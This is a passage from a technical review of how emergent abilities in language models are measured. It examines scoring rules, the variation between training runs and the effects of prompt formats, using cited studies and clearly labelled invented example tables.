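A multiple-choice answer is often a single letter, so p^L can't explain a jump there. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed the calculation from a model's probabilities to its accuracy and found a different problem. The calculation has four steps:

1. The model gives a log probability to the correct option, in competition with every other text it could have produced.
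2. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the available options gives the correct option's share.
4. The question earns a point if the correct option's share is the largest.

The wrong options affect the result from step 3 onwards. The table shows one invented question given to three models. Each successive model gives the correct option four times the probability the previous one did.

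| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two, each | Log probability of correct option | Correct option's share | Point | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1% | 0.8% | 0.1% | −4.6 | 50% | 1 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 4% | 8% | 2% | −3.2 | 25% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Large | 16% | 12% | 2% | −1.8 | 50% | 1 | 0.40 |

The log probability rises by the same amount at each step, but the share and the score for the question both fall and then recover, because the medium model now assigns a high probability to one wrong answer. The Brier score is continuous but has the same dip.

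Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed training compute on twelve benchmarks. Step 2 doesn't change rank correlations. Step 3 caused the fall on ARC-Challenge described earlier, from about 90% of questions with a strong correlation to 40%. Changing to the Brier score had little or no further effect, and changing to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The same ordering held in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic they checked.

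These movements also don't necessarily cancel out over many questions. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, and there may be no opposite change on another question. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together, which may make this easier. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude.

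This qualifies the 2023 advice to forecast with continuous scores, because a continuous score can still follow compute poorly. It also doesn't explain jumps in the average score on a whole test. Step 4 makes each question switch suddenly between zero and one, but the average over 1,000 questions rises gradually if they switch at different model sizes. The average jumps only if many questions switch at about the same size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends separating easy from hard questions, since mixing them can create an apparent threshold. An analyst can group the questions by the log probability that a small model gives to the correct option, then plot each group separately.

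### When tokens depend on one another

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that tokens are not independent, and assuming that they are can make the predicted exact-match score far off. If five-token answers average one wrong token each, independence implies a score of 33%. The actual score would be 80% if all the errors fell in the same fifth of the answers, and zero if every answer had exactly one error. An exact-match score could therefore jump without any change in the average number of errors, because the errors became concentrated in fewer answers.

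An analyst with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need the independence assumption. The probability of a whole answer is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the correct earlier tokens. The analyst should compute this product for each question before averaging. For example, suppose a model's chance of getting each token right is 99% on one five-token question and 60% on another. Its average chance of getting a full answer right is 51%, but raising the average per-token chance to the fifth power gives only 32%.

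A single hard token can also decide whether an answer counts as an exact match. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token. Their training runs still formed separate clusters of successes and failures (see the next section).

### Jumps that survive partial credit

Berti and colleagues list four tasks on which Wei and colleagues' results jump even when answers can earn partial credit: arithmetic with altered rules, facts about chemical elements, French-to-English translation, and transcription into phonetic symbols. The translation result used BLEU, which compares a translation with reference translations by counting the runs of one to four words they share. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU is itself a sharp rule. It multiplies the results for the four run lengths and takes a root, so a zero for any length makes the whole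 score zero. A perfect three-word translation gets zero because it contains no run of four words. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, the score fell steeply when the error rate per token rose slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

Partial credit therefore rules out the scoring rule as the cause of a jump only if the credit grows roughly in proportion to the number of correct tokens. The BLEU argument weakens the translation example, but it doesn't show that the ability developed gradually. Showing that would require rescoring the same translations with a rule that meets this condition.

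The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval, described earlier, is better evidence of a real jump because it also appeared in the correct option's share of the probability. Before the threshold, the Brier score improved but stayed no better than its chance value of 0.75.

The correct option's share of the probability is a better measure of the ability to pick the right answer than its log probability, because a model can give more probability to all four options just by becoming more familiar with the style of exam answers. On these two exams, the share stayed flat and then gradually rose. The log probability of the correct option may have been rising all along, and an earlier study by Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found such steady improvement on almost all BIG-Bench tasks. But Du and colleagues note that the wrong options were also becoming more probable, and that the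 correct and wrong options separated only near the end of training.

The clearest jump comes from a controlled experiment. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. They trained models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, then asked for details such as a person's birth city or employer. Recall stayed near zero until models reached a certain size, then rose quickly above 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the training text. The same jumps appeared in validation loss, which is a continuous measure.

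More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Reducing the number of different biographies, while keeping their total share of the text at 20%, did help a 410-million-parameter model:

| Different biographies | Recall (%) |
|---|---|
| 320,000 | 23.5 |
| 640,000 | 37.5 |
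| 720,000 | 39.8 |
| 800,000 | 1.2 |
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 |

Adding 11% more biographies to the set of 720,000 reduced recall almost to zero. Exact-match scoring can't explain a drop this large on such short answers. Even if every answer had three tokens, the chance of getting each token right would have to fall from about 74% to 23%.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by the model's limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever reduces the total loss most. While using extra capacity for web text reduces the loss more than using it for biographies, the model stores almost none of the biographies. When the model is large enough or the biographies are frequent enough, storing biographies reduces the loss more, and recall rises rapidly. The jump is sharp but predictable, because in the theory the critical share follows a power law in model size. The experimental results fit this, including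 some with real facts from Wikipedia.

The experiment shows that a jump can be real under a continuous score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, also concludes that the choice of scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. The experiment doesn't show how often such jumps happen in ordinary training. Biographies made up 10% to 40% of the text in its main comparison of model sizes, whereas Gu and colleagues put Wikipedia at less than 0.1% of the training text of OLMo 2, a recent open model family.

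### Which score to believe

Berti and colleagues also object to the GPT-3 plot in which accuracy, measured with more test questions, improves smoothly. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They ask whether the first rise isn't a significant jump.

A jump in exact-match score matters to anyone who needs the whole answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, and they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds. But a large rise can still be predictable. On the logarithmic plot, the small models' scores form a trend that leads to the large model's score, and a forecaster can use this trend even if users can't. The forecaster can extrapolate the log probability of the whole answer and convert the result into an exact-match forecast, as in the GPT-3 calculation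 above.

Researchers can also choose a smooth score after seeing the results as easily as a sharp one. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a researcher can pick a rule to create a jump or to remove it. Stretching the vertical axis in the right places can turn any rising curve into a straight line. A smooth curve is weak evidence of gradual learning if the researcher tried several scores before finding it.

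Windows on Theory describes a task, called parity, for which a smooth measure was hard to find. A network has to work out whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions in a string is odd or even. Both error and loss drop abruptly during training, but the weights on the relevant positions grow more gradually. Plotting those weights requires knowing which positions matter, which is what the network has to learn, so this measure can explain the jump only afterwards.

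The best protection is to choose one continuous score in advance and use it for every task. The log probability of the reference answer is a good default because it exists for any task with a fixed answer. It is less suitable for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as writing a program, because a model can get better at the task while assigning less probability to the reference solution. The researcher then has to test the chosen score by using it to forecast the results of a model they have not yet looked at.

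### A procedure

1. Before looking at any curves, the analyst chooses one strict score and one continuous score for each type of task. For written answers these can be exact match and the log probability of the whole reference answer. For multiple choice they can be accuracy and the correct option's share, with the log probability of every option as a further check.
2. During testing, the software saves each model's full output, the log probability of every token in the reference answer and the log probability of every option. With these, anyone can calculate a new score later without running the models again.
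3. The analyst plots the scores one above the other against the same horizontal axis, with error bars and the chance level for each. For the Brier score on four options, chance is 0.75.
4. The analyst repeats the plot for easy, medium and hard questions.
5. The analyst hides the largest model's results, extrapolates the continuous score from the others, converts the forecast into the strict score and compares it with the hidden result.

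| Strict score | Continuous score | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps | Rises steadily, and the converted forecast is accurate | The scoring rule accounts for the sharpness. Users still face a sudden gain in correct answers, but it was predictable. |
| Jumps | Rises steadily, but the converted forecast fails | Something improved early, but it doesn't explain the jump. Errors may have become more concentrated, or partial credit may have gone to an easier skill. |
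| Jumps | Log probability rises steadily, but the correct option's share stays at chance and then jumps | The models became more familiar with all the options before they could tell them apart. The jump in telling them apart remains unexplained. |
| Jumps | Jumps at the same model size | The scoring rule is probably not the cause. The training seed, the prompt and the training data are the next suspects. |
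| Stays flat | Rises steadily | Larger models may soon start to score. The absence of correct answers so far is not evidence that the ability is out of reach. |

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends varying the prompts, removing their worked examples, and looking inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump. A jump that remains after all of these checks is better evidence of emergence than one that has been shown to remain only after a change of scoring rule.

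Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities this procedure needs. The analyst can instead sample many answers to each question and measure the share that are fully correct. This score is still strict, but it can detect very low success rates. Edit distance and marks for intermediate steps also need only the text of the answers. If the only evidence is a single accuracy figure per model, the analyst can report that accuracy jumped but can't tell whether the scoring rule caused the jump.

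## Why one training run per model size can mislead

A jump that appears under both strict and continuous scores may still come from luck in training, because most capability curves plot only one training run per model size. If some runs learn a skill and others with the same size, design and data never do, the curve can jump even though the chance of learning the skill rises only gradually with size.

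### How rising odds look like a jump

Suppose that a run which learns a skill scores 90%, a run which fails scores 5%, and these two scores are the same at every model size. Only p, the chance of success, changes with size. The average over many runs is

average = p × 90 + (1 − p) × 5

| Model | Chance of success | Average of all runs (%) | Most common result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5 | 5 |
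| 2 | 30% | 30.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 60% | 56 | 90 |
| 4 | 90% | 81.5 | 90 |

The average rises by 17 points, then by 25.5 points twice. The most common result jumps by 85 points between the second and third models.

An analyst with one run per size will see a score of either 5 or 90 at each size. In 71% of cases the curve has one upward jump and no falls, but the jump's location depends on luck. It is between the second and third models in 34% of cases, between the third and fourth in 23%, and between the first and second in 15%. In another 25% of cases the curve falls by 85 points somewhere. These include the 7% of all cases in which it starts high, dips and ends high, like U-shaped scaling.

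More test questions can't fix this, because each run's score is already accurate. More runs help, but slowly. The standard deviation between runs is 85 × √(p(1 − p)), or 42 points for the third model, so an average of three runs still has a standard error of 24 points. One failed run is also poor evidence that models of that size can't learn the skill, since nine out of ten developers who trained the smallest model once would see no sign of it.

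### Hundreds of runs at each size

Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by training small transformers from scratch, in work that first appeared as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They used two tasks that require a model to handle longer sequences than it saw in training:

- **Addition.** The model adds two numbers and writes the answer backwards, with labels that mark each digit's position. Training examples had up to 35 digits and the test had 40. Each model size had 200 seeds.
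- **Counting.** The model receives two numbers and writes out every whole number from the first to the second. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers and the test had 60. Each size had 250 seeds.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and their width separately. At many sizes, the addition runs formed two groups, one with very low accuracy and one with very high accuracy. As the models grew, the most common score jumped while the average rose more smoothly. They then counted every run above 20% accuracy as a success. Both the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except for a sharp change between two and three layers.

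This also explains why they found both steep and nearly straight curves among their seeds. Each point on a curve is a separate draw, even when researchers use the same seed number at every size, as they often do. The starting weights of a wide model have no meaningful relation to those of a narrow one with the same seed number. The curve jumps when one draw comes from the failing group and the next from the successful group.

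The exception at three layers shows that something did change abruptly. Zhao and colleagues compared the runs at each size with those of the largest model using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. The distance fell sharply when the addition models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads, because a group of highly successful runs appeared there for the first time. They call this size the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, when success became more likely than failure.

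Counting also requires a minimum capacity. Single-layer models all failed on sequences of 60 numbers, whatever their width, although they were nearly perfect on sequences of 30.

A curve with one run per size would therefore put the threshold too high. Many runs per size locate it more accurately, but they can't show that success is impossible below it. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5%, by the same calculation as for a model that gets all 200 questions wrong. Layer counts are also whole numbers, so more runs can't show whether the change between two and three layers is gradual.

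### From toy tasks to language

For a more realistic test, Zhao and colleagues used two open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomized the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer, continued training on a mixture of news articles and exam questions, and tested the resulting models on MMLU. The experiments used 80 seeds per setting, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

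The MMLU results again formed clusters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different skills compete for a small model's limited capacity, and that the starting weights and data order influence which skills get it. Here the skill may be answering in the required format, which the next section covers. The distribution of general training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at loss would have no reason to suspect that the runs formed separate groups on MMLU.

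In their third experiment, they trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions, again with 80 seeds per setting. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should write "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, and every question in the training data fits both rules. The test uses sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only moving the main auxiliary works. A model scores 100% if it has learned to move the main auxiliary and 0% if it has learned to move the first.

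The training data also contained statements that the model only had to copy. Some had a clause embedded in the middle, which encourages the model to learn the correct rule. When these statements with an embedded clause made up 10% of the copied statements, the average test score jumped from near zero to about 80%. At 10%, some runs still scored zero, while others scored between 80% and 100%.

Here the average jumped too. If failed runs score zero and no run can score above 100%, an average of 80% means that at least 80% of the runs succeeded, so the chance of success must have risen steeply as the training data changed. Averaging over repeated runs makes some jumps look gradual, but not all.

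Model size had a different effect. With 90% embedded sentences, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. An analyst with one run of each size could therefore see a rise of 30 points or a fall of 70. If 70% of the six-layer models had scored 100% and the rest zero, the average would have been about the same at both sizes, hiding the change.

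### Checking that there are two groups

A strict scoring rule can make a single group of runs look like two. Suppose the runs' error rates per digit are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 100%, with no clusters. If the answer has 40 digits and all of them must be right, 36% of runs will score above 90%, 31% will score below 10%, and only a third will score in between.

Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with continuous scores. For addition and counting, they used the score based on the hardest token in each answer, because errors are rare in these tasks and an average over all tokens would hide them. The two groups remained, although the failing group was more spread out in counting. On MMLU, loss separated some groups of poorly performing models that accuracy had combined. So the scoring rule doesn't explain the clusters, though it can affect how many an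 analyst sees.

A histogram of a few dozen runs can show two humps by chance, so the analyst also needs a statistical test. The usual choice is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. The analyst sorts the runs by score and draws a staircase that climbs by one equal step at each run. When the runs form a single group, the staircase gets steeper up to the group's peak and then flatter. Two groups make it steepen, flatten and steepen again.
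2. The computer finds the curve with a single peak that comes closest to the staircase. The dip is the largest vertical gap that remains between them.
3. The computer draws many artificial samples of the same size from a uniform distribution, in which every score is equally likely, and calculates their dips. With large samples, this is the single-group distribution that most easily passes for two groups.
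4. The share of artificial dips at least as large as the real one is the p-value. A small value is evidence against a single group.

When all the runs within each group have practically the same score, the dip is half the smaller group's share of the runs. For the four models in the first table, it would be 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. The test therefore detects an even split most easily and can miss cases where only a few runs succeed or fail. Zhao and colleagues report that the clusters in loss on the question task were statistically significant by this test.

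A non-significant result doesn't show that the runs form one group. *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions* tried the test on samples of 31,000 points, half from each of two bell-shaped groups. The test reliably detected two groups only when their centres were about 2.4 standard deviations apart, although in theory such a mixture has two peaks once the distance exceeds 2 standard deviations. With only a few dozen runs, the groups would have to be much further apart for the test to detect them reliably.

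The bimodality coefficient is a quicker alternative. For large samples it is

coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided the scores are and kurtosis how heavy their tails are. Values above 0.555 suggest two groups. But a single group with a long tail can also score high: an exponential distribution, which has one peak at zero, gives 0.556. *Good things peak in pairs* points out that the coefficient has no known probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test. It advises using both measures and looking at the plotted scores when they disagree.

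### U-shaped averages

Changing odds can also make an average fall and recover. This happened in the counting task when Zhao and colleagues kept four layers and made them wider. The average score formed a U, but the average among successful runs, which here meant those with at least 50% accuracy, kept rising. The share of successful runs fell and then rose. These invented numbers show the same effect, with failed runs at 5%:

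| Model | Chance of success | Average of successful runs (%) | Average of all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 65 |
| 2 | 50% | 85 | 45 |
| 3 | 40% | 90 | 39 |
| 4 | 90% | 95 | 86 |

The U reflects a real difference in the odds that a training run fails. A developer who can afford only one run is more likely to end up with a failed model at the third size than at the first. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from the U that mid-sized models are less capable once they have learned the task.

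The cut-off for success could also exaggerate the rise in the rising column. If some successful runs get worse and drop below 50%, they leave the successful group and no longer lower its average. This matters little when the two groups are far apart, but more when the failing group is spread out, as it was in counting. Analysts can check for this by moving the cut-off and seeing whether the trend remains.

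It is still unclear why wider models succeeded less often. The training settings may have suited some widths better than others, since Zhao and colleagues list a single learning rate for all the counting models, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to such settings. Tuning the settings separately at each width would show whether the U-shaped curve remains.

### Do ordinary training runs split into groups?

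The evidence for this mechanism is strongest on toy tasks. The Qwen2.5 experiment used real language models, but it replaced their upper layers instead of training whole models again. This could exaggerate the clusters, because the new layers have little time to relearn how to use the rest of the model. It could also understate them, because all the runs share the same lower layers. No one has published hundreds of complete runs of a frontier model, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

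*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best public set of repeated runs. It adds nine training runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, this makes ten runs per size and about 7,000 saved checkpoints. Each run at a given size uses a different random seed, which changes both the starting weights and how the software packs documents into training sequences.

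Van der Wal and colleagues found that training was "largely stable", with average scores differing little between seeds of the same size. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, whose loss suddenly spiked and whose scores dropped. Statistics of these two models' parameters looked unusual long before the scores fell. But predicting a run's final score reliably from such statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have saved little computing.

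This stability is weaker evidence about jumps than it seems. On the harder tests, such as ARC-Challenge, every model scored at chance, so those tests could not reveal some runs succeeding where others failed. Runs with similar scores also differed on individual questions, where agreement between two runs of the same size was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The rule for identifying unusual runs, a score more than two standard deviations from the average, works only when failures are rare. If three out of ten runs fail completely and the rest succeed, the failures lie only about 1.5 standard deviations from the average.

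A narrower test on the same five sizes did find a split. Baherwani and colleagues gave ten runs of each Pythia model a sequence that counts from 1 to 9 and then starts again, and checked whether the model predicted the final 9. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million parameters and at 410 million. That is strong evidence that larger models are more likely to learn the task, although ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 74%. The test used only one simple sequence, so it can't show how common such splits are among the skills that matter to users.

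Larger models can also vary between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The differences remained large when every run read the data in the same order. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable. The ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained also varied, as an earlier section described, but they are not public, so other researchers can't search them for clusters.

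Fine-tuning adds more random variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the choice of 1,000 test questions gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, but variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. If an analyst fine-tunes every model in a family before testing it, using several fine-tuning seeds per model takes little compute and removes part of the noise, but the analyst still can't tell what another run of the original training would have produced.

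### When only one run is affordable

Most developers can't train a large model twice. They can still reduce the risk of mistaking luck for a threshold.

- **Repeat small models.** When training text grows in proportion to size, a model one-third as large costs one-ninth as much, so nine small runs cost the same as one large one. If the small runs split into two groups, the large run may also be one of two possible outcomes. If they all fail, they may simply be below the minimum capacity.
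- **Repeat one point that matters.** *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) ran its main experiments once but repeated one comparison at 3 billion parameters with three seeds. Extra training on synthetic data improved the average score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so that result held up. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so one seed could have given the wrong sign. For a capability curve, the sizes just before and after the jump are the best ones to repeat.
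- **Allow for what a few runs can miss.** Three successes out of three are compatible with a success rate of only 37%. If the true rate is 10%, three runs will all fail 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.
- **Retune a failed small model.** A different learning rate may rescue it. If so, the failure came from the settings and says little about size.
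- **Add sizes near the jump.** One run at each of several closely spaced sizes costs about as much as several runs at one size. If the scores switch back and forth between low and high, changing odds are a likely explanation. A single clean leap is weaker evidence against them, because luck alone often produces one.
- **Use public runs.** PolyPythias lets an analyst check a new task on ten seeds per size without training anything, as long as models of up to 410 million parameters can do the task at all.

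When there is only one training run per model size, the result should be worded as a description of those runs, such as "The 10-billion-parameter run solved the task and the 1-billion-parameter run did not." "The ability appears at 10 billion parameters" is a broader claim about all the runs a developer might have trained at those sizes. The narrower statement is enough for someone deciding whether to use one finished model, because they only need to know whether that model has the skill. Forecasting whether the next model will have it requires an estimate of how often runs of a given size learn the skill, which can't be made from one run per size.

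## Sudden changes caused by prompts and answer formats

The same trained model can get different scores on a task depending on how the question is worded and how the scoring software reads the answer. If only larger models can answer in the required format, the curve jumps at the size where models learn that format, regardless of how much they know about the subject.

### How a required format makes a cliff

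Suppose a prompt tells the model to put its answer alone on the last line, and the software gives no credit to a response that breaks this rule. Then

measured accuracy = share of valid answers × accuracy among valid answers

The invented models below differ only modestly in knowledge, here meaning the share of questions they would get right if the format caused no errors.

| Model | Knowledge (%) | Valid answers (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
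|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 50 | 90 | 45 |
| 4 | 55 | 98 | 54 |

Measured accuracy rises tenfold between the second and third models, mostly because the share of valid answers grows ninefold, while knowledge grows by only a ninth. This jump is the prompt-sensitive cliff from the earlier table of shapes. If another prompt let the model answer anywhere in its response, the curve would follow the knowledge column, which is a straight line.

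A continuous score doesn't necessarily remove this kind of jump. A model that tends to answer in full sentences gives a low probability to the bare answer, even when its full sentence would be correct.

Dividing measured accuracy by the share of valid answers only roughly recovers the knowledge column. On a test of 200 questions, the first model gives ten valid answers, so the estimate of its knowledge is 40 ± 30 points. The estimate may also be biased, because a model might follow the required format mainly on easy questions. Using a looser rule to read answers is better than dividing.

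A score near zero on a multiple-choice test is often a sign of a format failure, because even guessing would do better. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower of their two clusters on MMLU, which was near 0%, this way.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, describes a test whose software reads only the final line of each response, so a model that identifies the right technique earlier gets no credit. The audit gave ten models the same questions with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason first. The gap between a model's best and worst result was typically 7 points but reached 40. The three prompts also produced different responses, so the gap combines the software's failures to read answers with real differences in performance.

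### Choosing a letter or scoring each answer's text

Multiple-choice tests have two common formats. For example, a question might ask what the Earth's core is mostly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and the four labelled options, and the model has to predict "B". In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The software inserts each option in turn as the answer, calculates its probability and picks the most probable one.

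The cloze format resembles ordinary text, so even a weak model can use it. But the model can't compare the options, and an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others. The letter format allows comparison, but the model first has to learn that a letter stands for the text beside it.

Until it learns this, its letters are guesses. The formula then becomes

score = f × knowledge + (1 − f) × chance level

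where f is the share of questions on which the model can use the letters. With the numbers from the first table and a chance level of 25%, the four models would score 26, 27, 48 and 54. This looks exactly like an ability that is absent in two models and suddenly present in the third, and every answer is valid.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on MMLU in both letter and cloze formats. Early in training, the letter score was at chance while the cloze score was already above it. The letter score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and ended well above the cloze score, which levelled off.

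They then compared 15 finished models on ARC-Challenge. The weakest eight were close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. Among the strongest, Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. A plot of only the letter scores would show a flat stretch and then a steep climb, while a plot of only the cloze scores would show a much gentler slope.

Researchers almost always have models answer MMLU questions with letters, so the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may partly reflect models learning the format. Measuring the correct option's share of the probability can't rule this out, because that share also stays at chance until a model connects the letters with the options. But learning the format can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues found a similar threshold on GSM8K, where models write out a number.

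Published scores with the same label can come from either format. For example, Llama3-8B's score on ARC-Challenge with 25 examples is 60.2% on a public leaderboard, which used cloze, and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, which used letters.

### What OLMES fixes, and what its scores do to a curve

OLMES is a standard meant to end this confusion. For ten multiple-choice tests, it specifies:

- the exact wording of the prompt, including a space before each option's letter so that the software treats it as the same token as the letter in the answer;
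- five hand-picked examples, with correct answers spread over the letters;
- a random sample of 1,000 questions for most tests with more than 1,500;
- a correction for the length or rarity of the answers in cloze format.

The correction is necessary because a long answer has a lower probability than a short one, whether or not it is right. OLMES divides the log probability by the number of characters on tests such as HellaSwag. On tests with unusual answers, such as ARC-Challenge, it uses

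ln(probability of the answer after the question / probability of the answer without the question)

so that a rare phrase doesn't lose merely because it is rare.

OLMES runs every model in both formats and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo family, follows the same rule. This rule is reasonable for judging finished models, because it gives weak and strong models a format they can use. But it can bend a curve at the point where the better format changes. On ARC-Challenge, OLMES reports 54.2% for Llama2-7B, from cloze, and 67.3% for Llama2-13B, from letters, a rise of 13 points. On the leaderboard, which used cloze for both models, the rise is 6 points. The two setups also differ in their examples and length correction, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

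Plotting cloze and letter scores as separate lines is safer for a capability curve. If the letter line rises above chance where the cloze line is already rising steadily, the models have probably just learned to answer with letters.

Which format gives the higher score also depends on the test. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports average MMLU scores of 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze, but cloze scored higher on some other tests. For each test, the same format scored higher for nearly all models.

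Even with both lines, "knowledge" may not be one quantity. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed a set of facts through one training run and recorded when the model could first give them in different forms.

| Form of the question | Training step |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 70,000 |
| Open question | 85,000 |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 |
| Negated multiple choice | 868,000 |

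Facts also didn't all become available in a format once the model could handle it. By the expected step, only 32% of them had appeared in sentence completion, and 72% in multiple choice. A model can therefore know a fact in one format and not in another, which the formula with a single knowledge figure doesn't account for.

Strong models show large gaps too. In *EduArt* (2026), a test of art history, models that scored above 94% on multiple choice could score below 25% when they had to complete a text. Recalling a name is harder than recognizing it, so not all of this gap should count as a format effect.

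### Extra demands that hide small models' abilities

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies an idea from research on children to language models. A child may have an ability but fail a test of it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call these extra difficulties task demands. Hu and Frank expected them to lower small models' scores more than large models' scores.

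The study tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned, and compared their results on an easier and a more demanding version of each of four tasks.

| Task | Easier version | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers | Write the answer |
| Trick questions with a tempting wrong answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers | Write the answer |
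| Predicting the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability directly | Ask which word comes next, then measure its probability |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Ask which sentence is more grammatical |

The easier versions resemble the cloze format. For tasks marked right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap between versions as the difference in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy. If a small model scores 50% on the easier version and 20% on the harder one, the gap is 1.39. If a large model scores 80% and 60%, the gap is 0.98.

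The gap shrank with model size on digit patterns, word prediction and grammar. This trend was statistically significant for all three, though only narrowly for grammar. The gap also shrank on trick questions, but not significantly. In the Pythia models, however, the gap hardly changed with size on digit patterns and trick questions. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because these models were trained on much less text.

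They also tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 7B on two of the tasks. On word prediction, the probability measured directly rose quickly and levelled off, while the probability measured after a question kept rising for longer. Using only questions would therefore have dated the ability too late.

Guessing might explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that knows nothing will still get some answers right when it chooses from a list, but almost none when it has to write them. The gap would then shrink as models improve from these minimum scores, even if the demands affected all of them equally. This objection doesn't apply to word prediction, because both versions measure the probability of the same word. Word prediction also had the strongest statistical evidence. Hu and Frank used only one prompt for each demanding version of the language tasks, but they cite earlier work that found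 a similar gap with three prompts.

### Examples and written-out reasoning

Worked examples in a prompt can make the task clearer, and a model that infers the task from them is using in-context learning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model is instructed to write out its reasoning before it answers. Either technique can help large models more than small ones and so steepen the curve of performance against model size.

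For chain of thought, the reason is the same one that makes exact-match scores steep: every step has to be right. These invented numbers are for a problem with five steps:

| Model | Each step right (%) | All five steps right (%) | Right when answering directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 8 | 15 |
| Medium | 80 | 33 | 22 |
| Large | 95 | 77 | 30 |

Writing out the steps hurts the small model and more than doubles the large model's score. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described this pattern in real models, where chain of thought overtook direct answers only at around 100 billion parameters, a size specific to the models and training methods of the time. A long chain can also exceed the maximum length, as in Qi and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, and the model then fails a reasoning problem because of the format.

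Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* After more than 1,000 experiments, they conclude that the abilities researchers had called emergent come from a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. According to a summary of their work, these abilities are therefore not inherently unpredictable or uncontrollable.

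But instruction-tuned models can solve many tasks without examples. Lu and colleagues answer that instruction tuning lets a model trigger in-context learning without them. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) defends this view, mainly on the evidence that tuned models without examples and untuned models with examples succeed on largely the same tasks. On this account, in-context learning gets stronger as models grow, and a model can solve a task once its in-context learning is strong enough.

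The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Some tasks are easier than others, so two quite different methods could also succeed on largely the same tasks. A better test would use tasks of equal difficulty for which the theory predicts different results.

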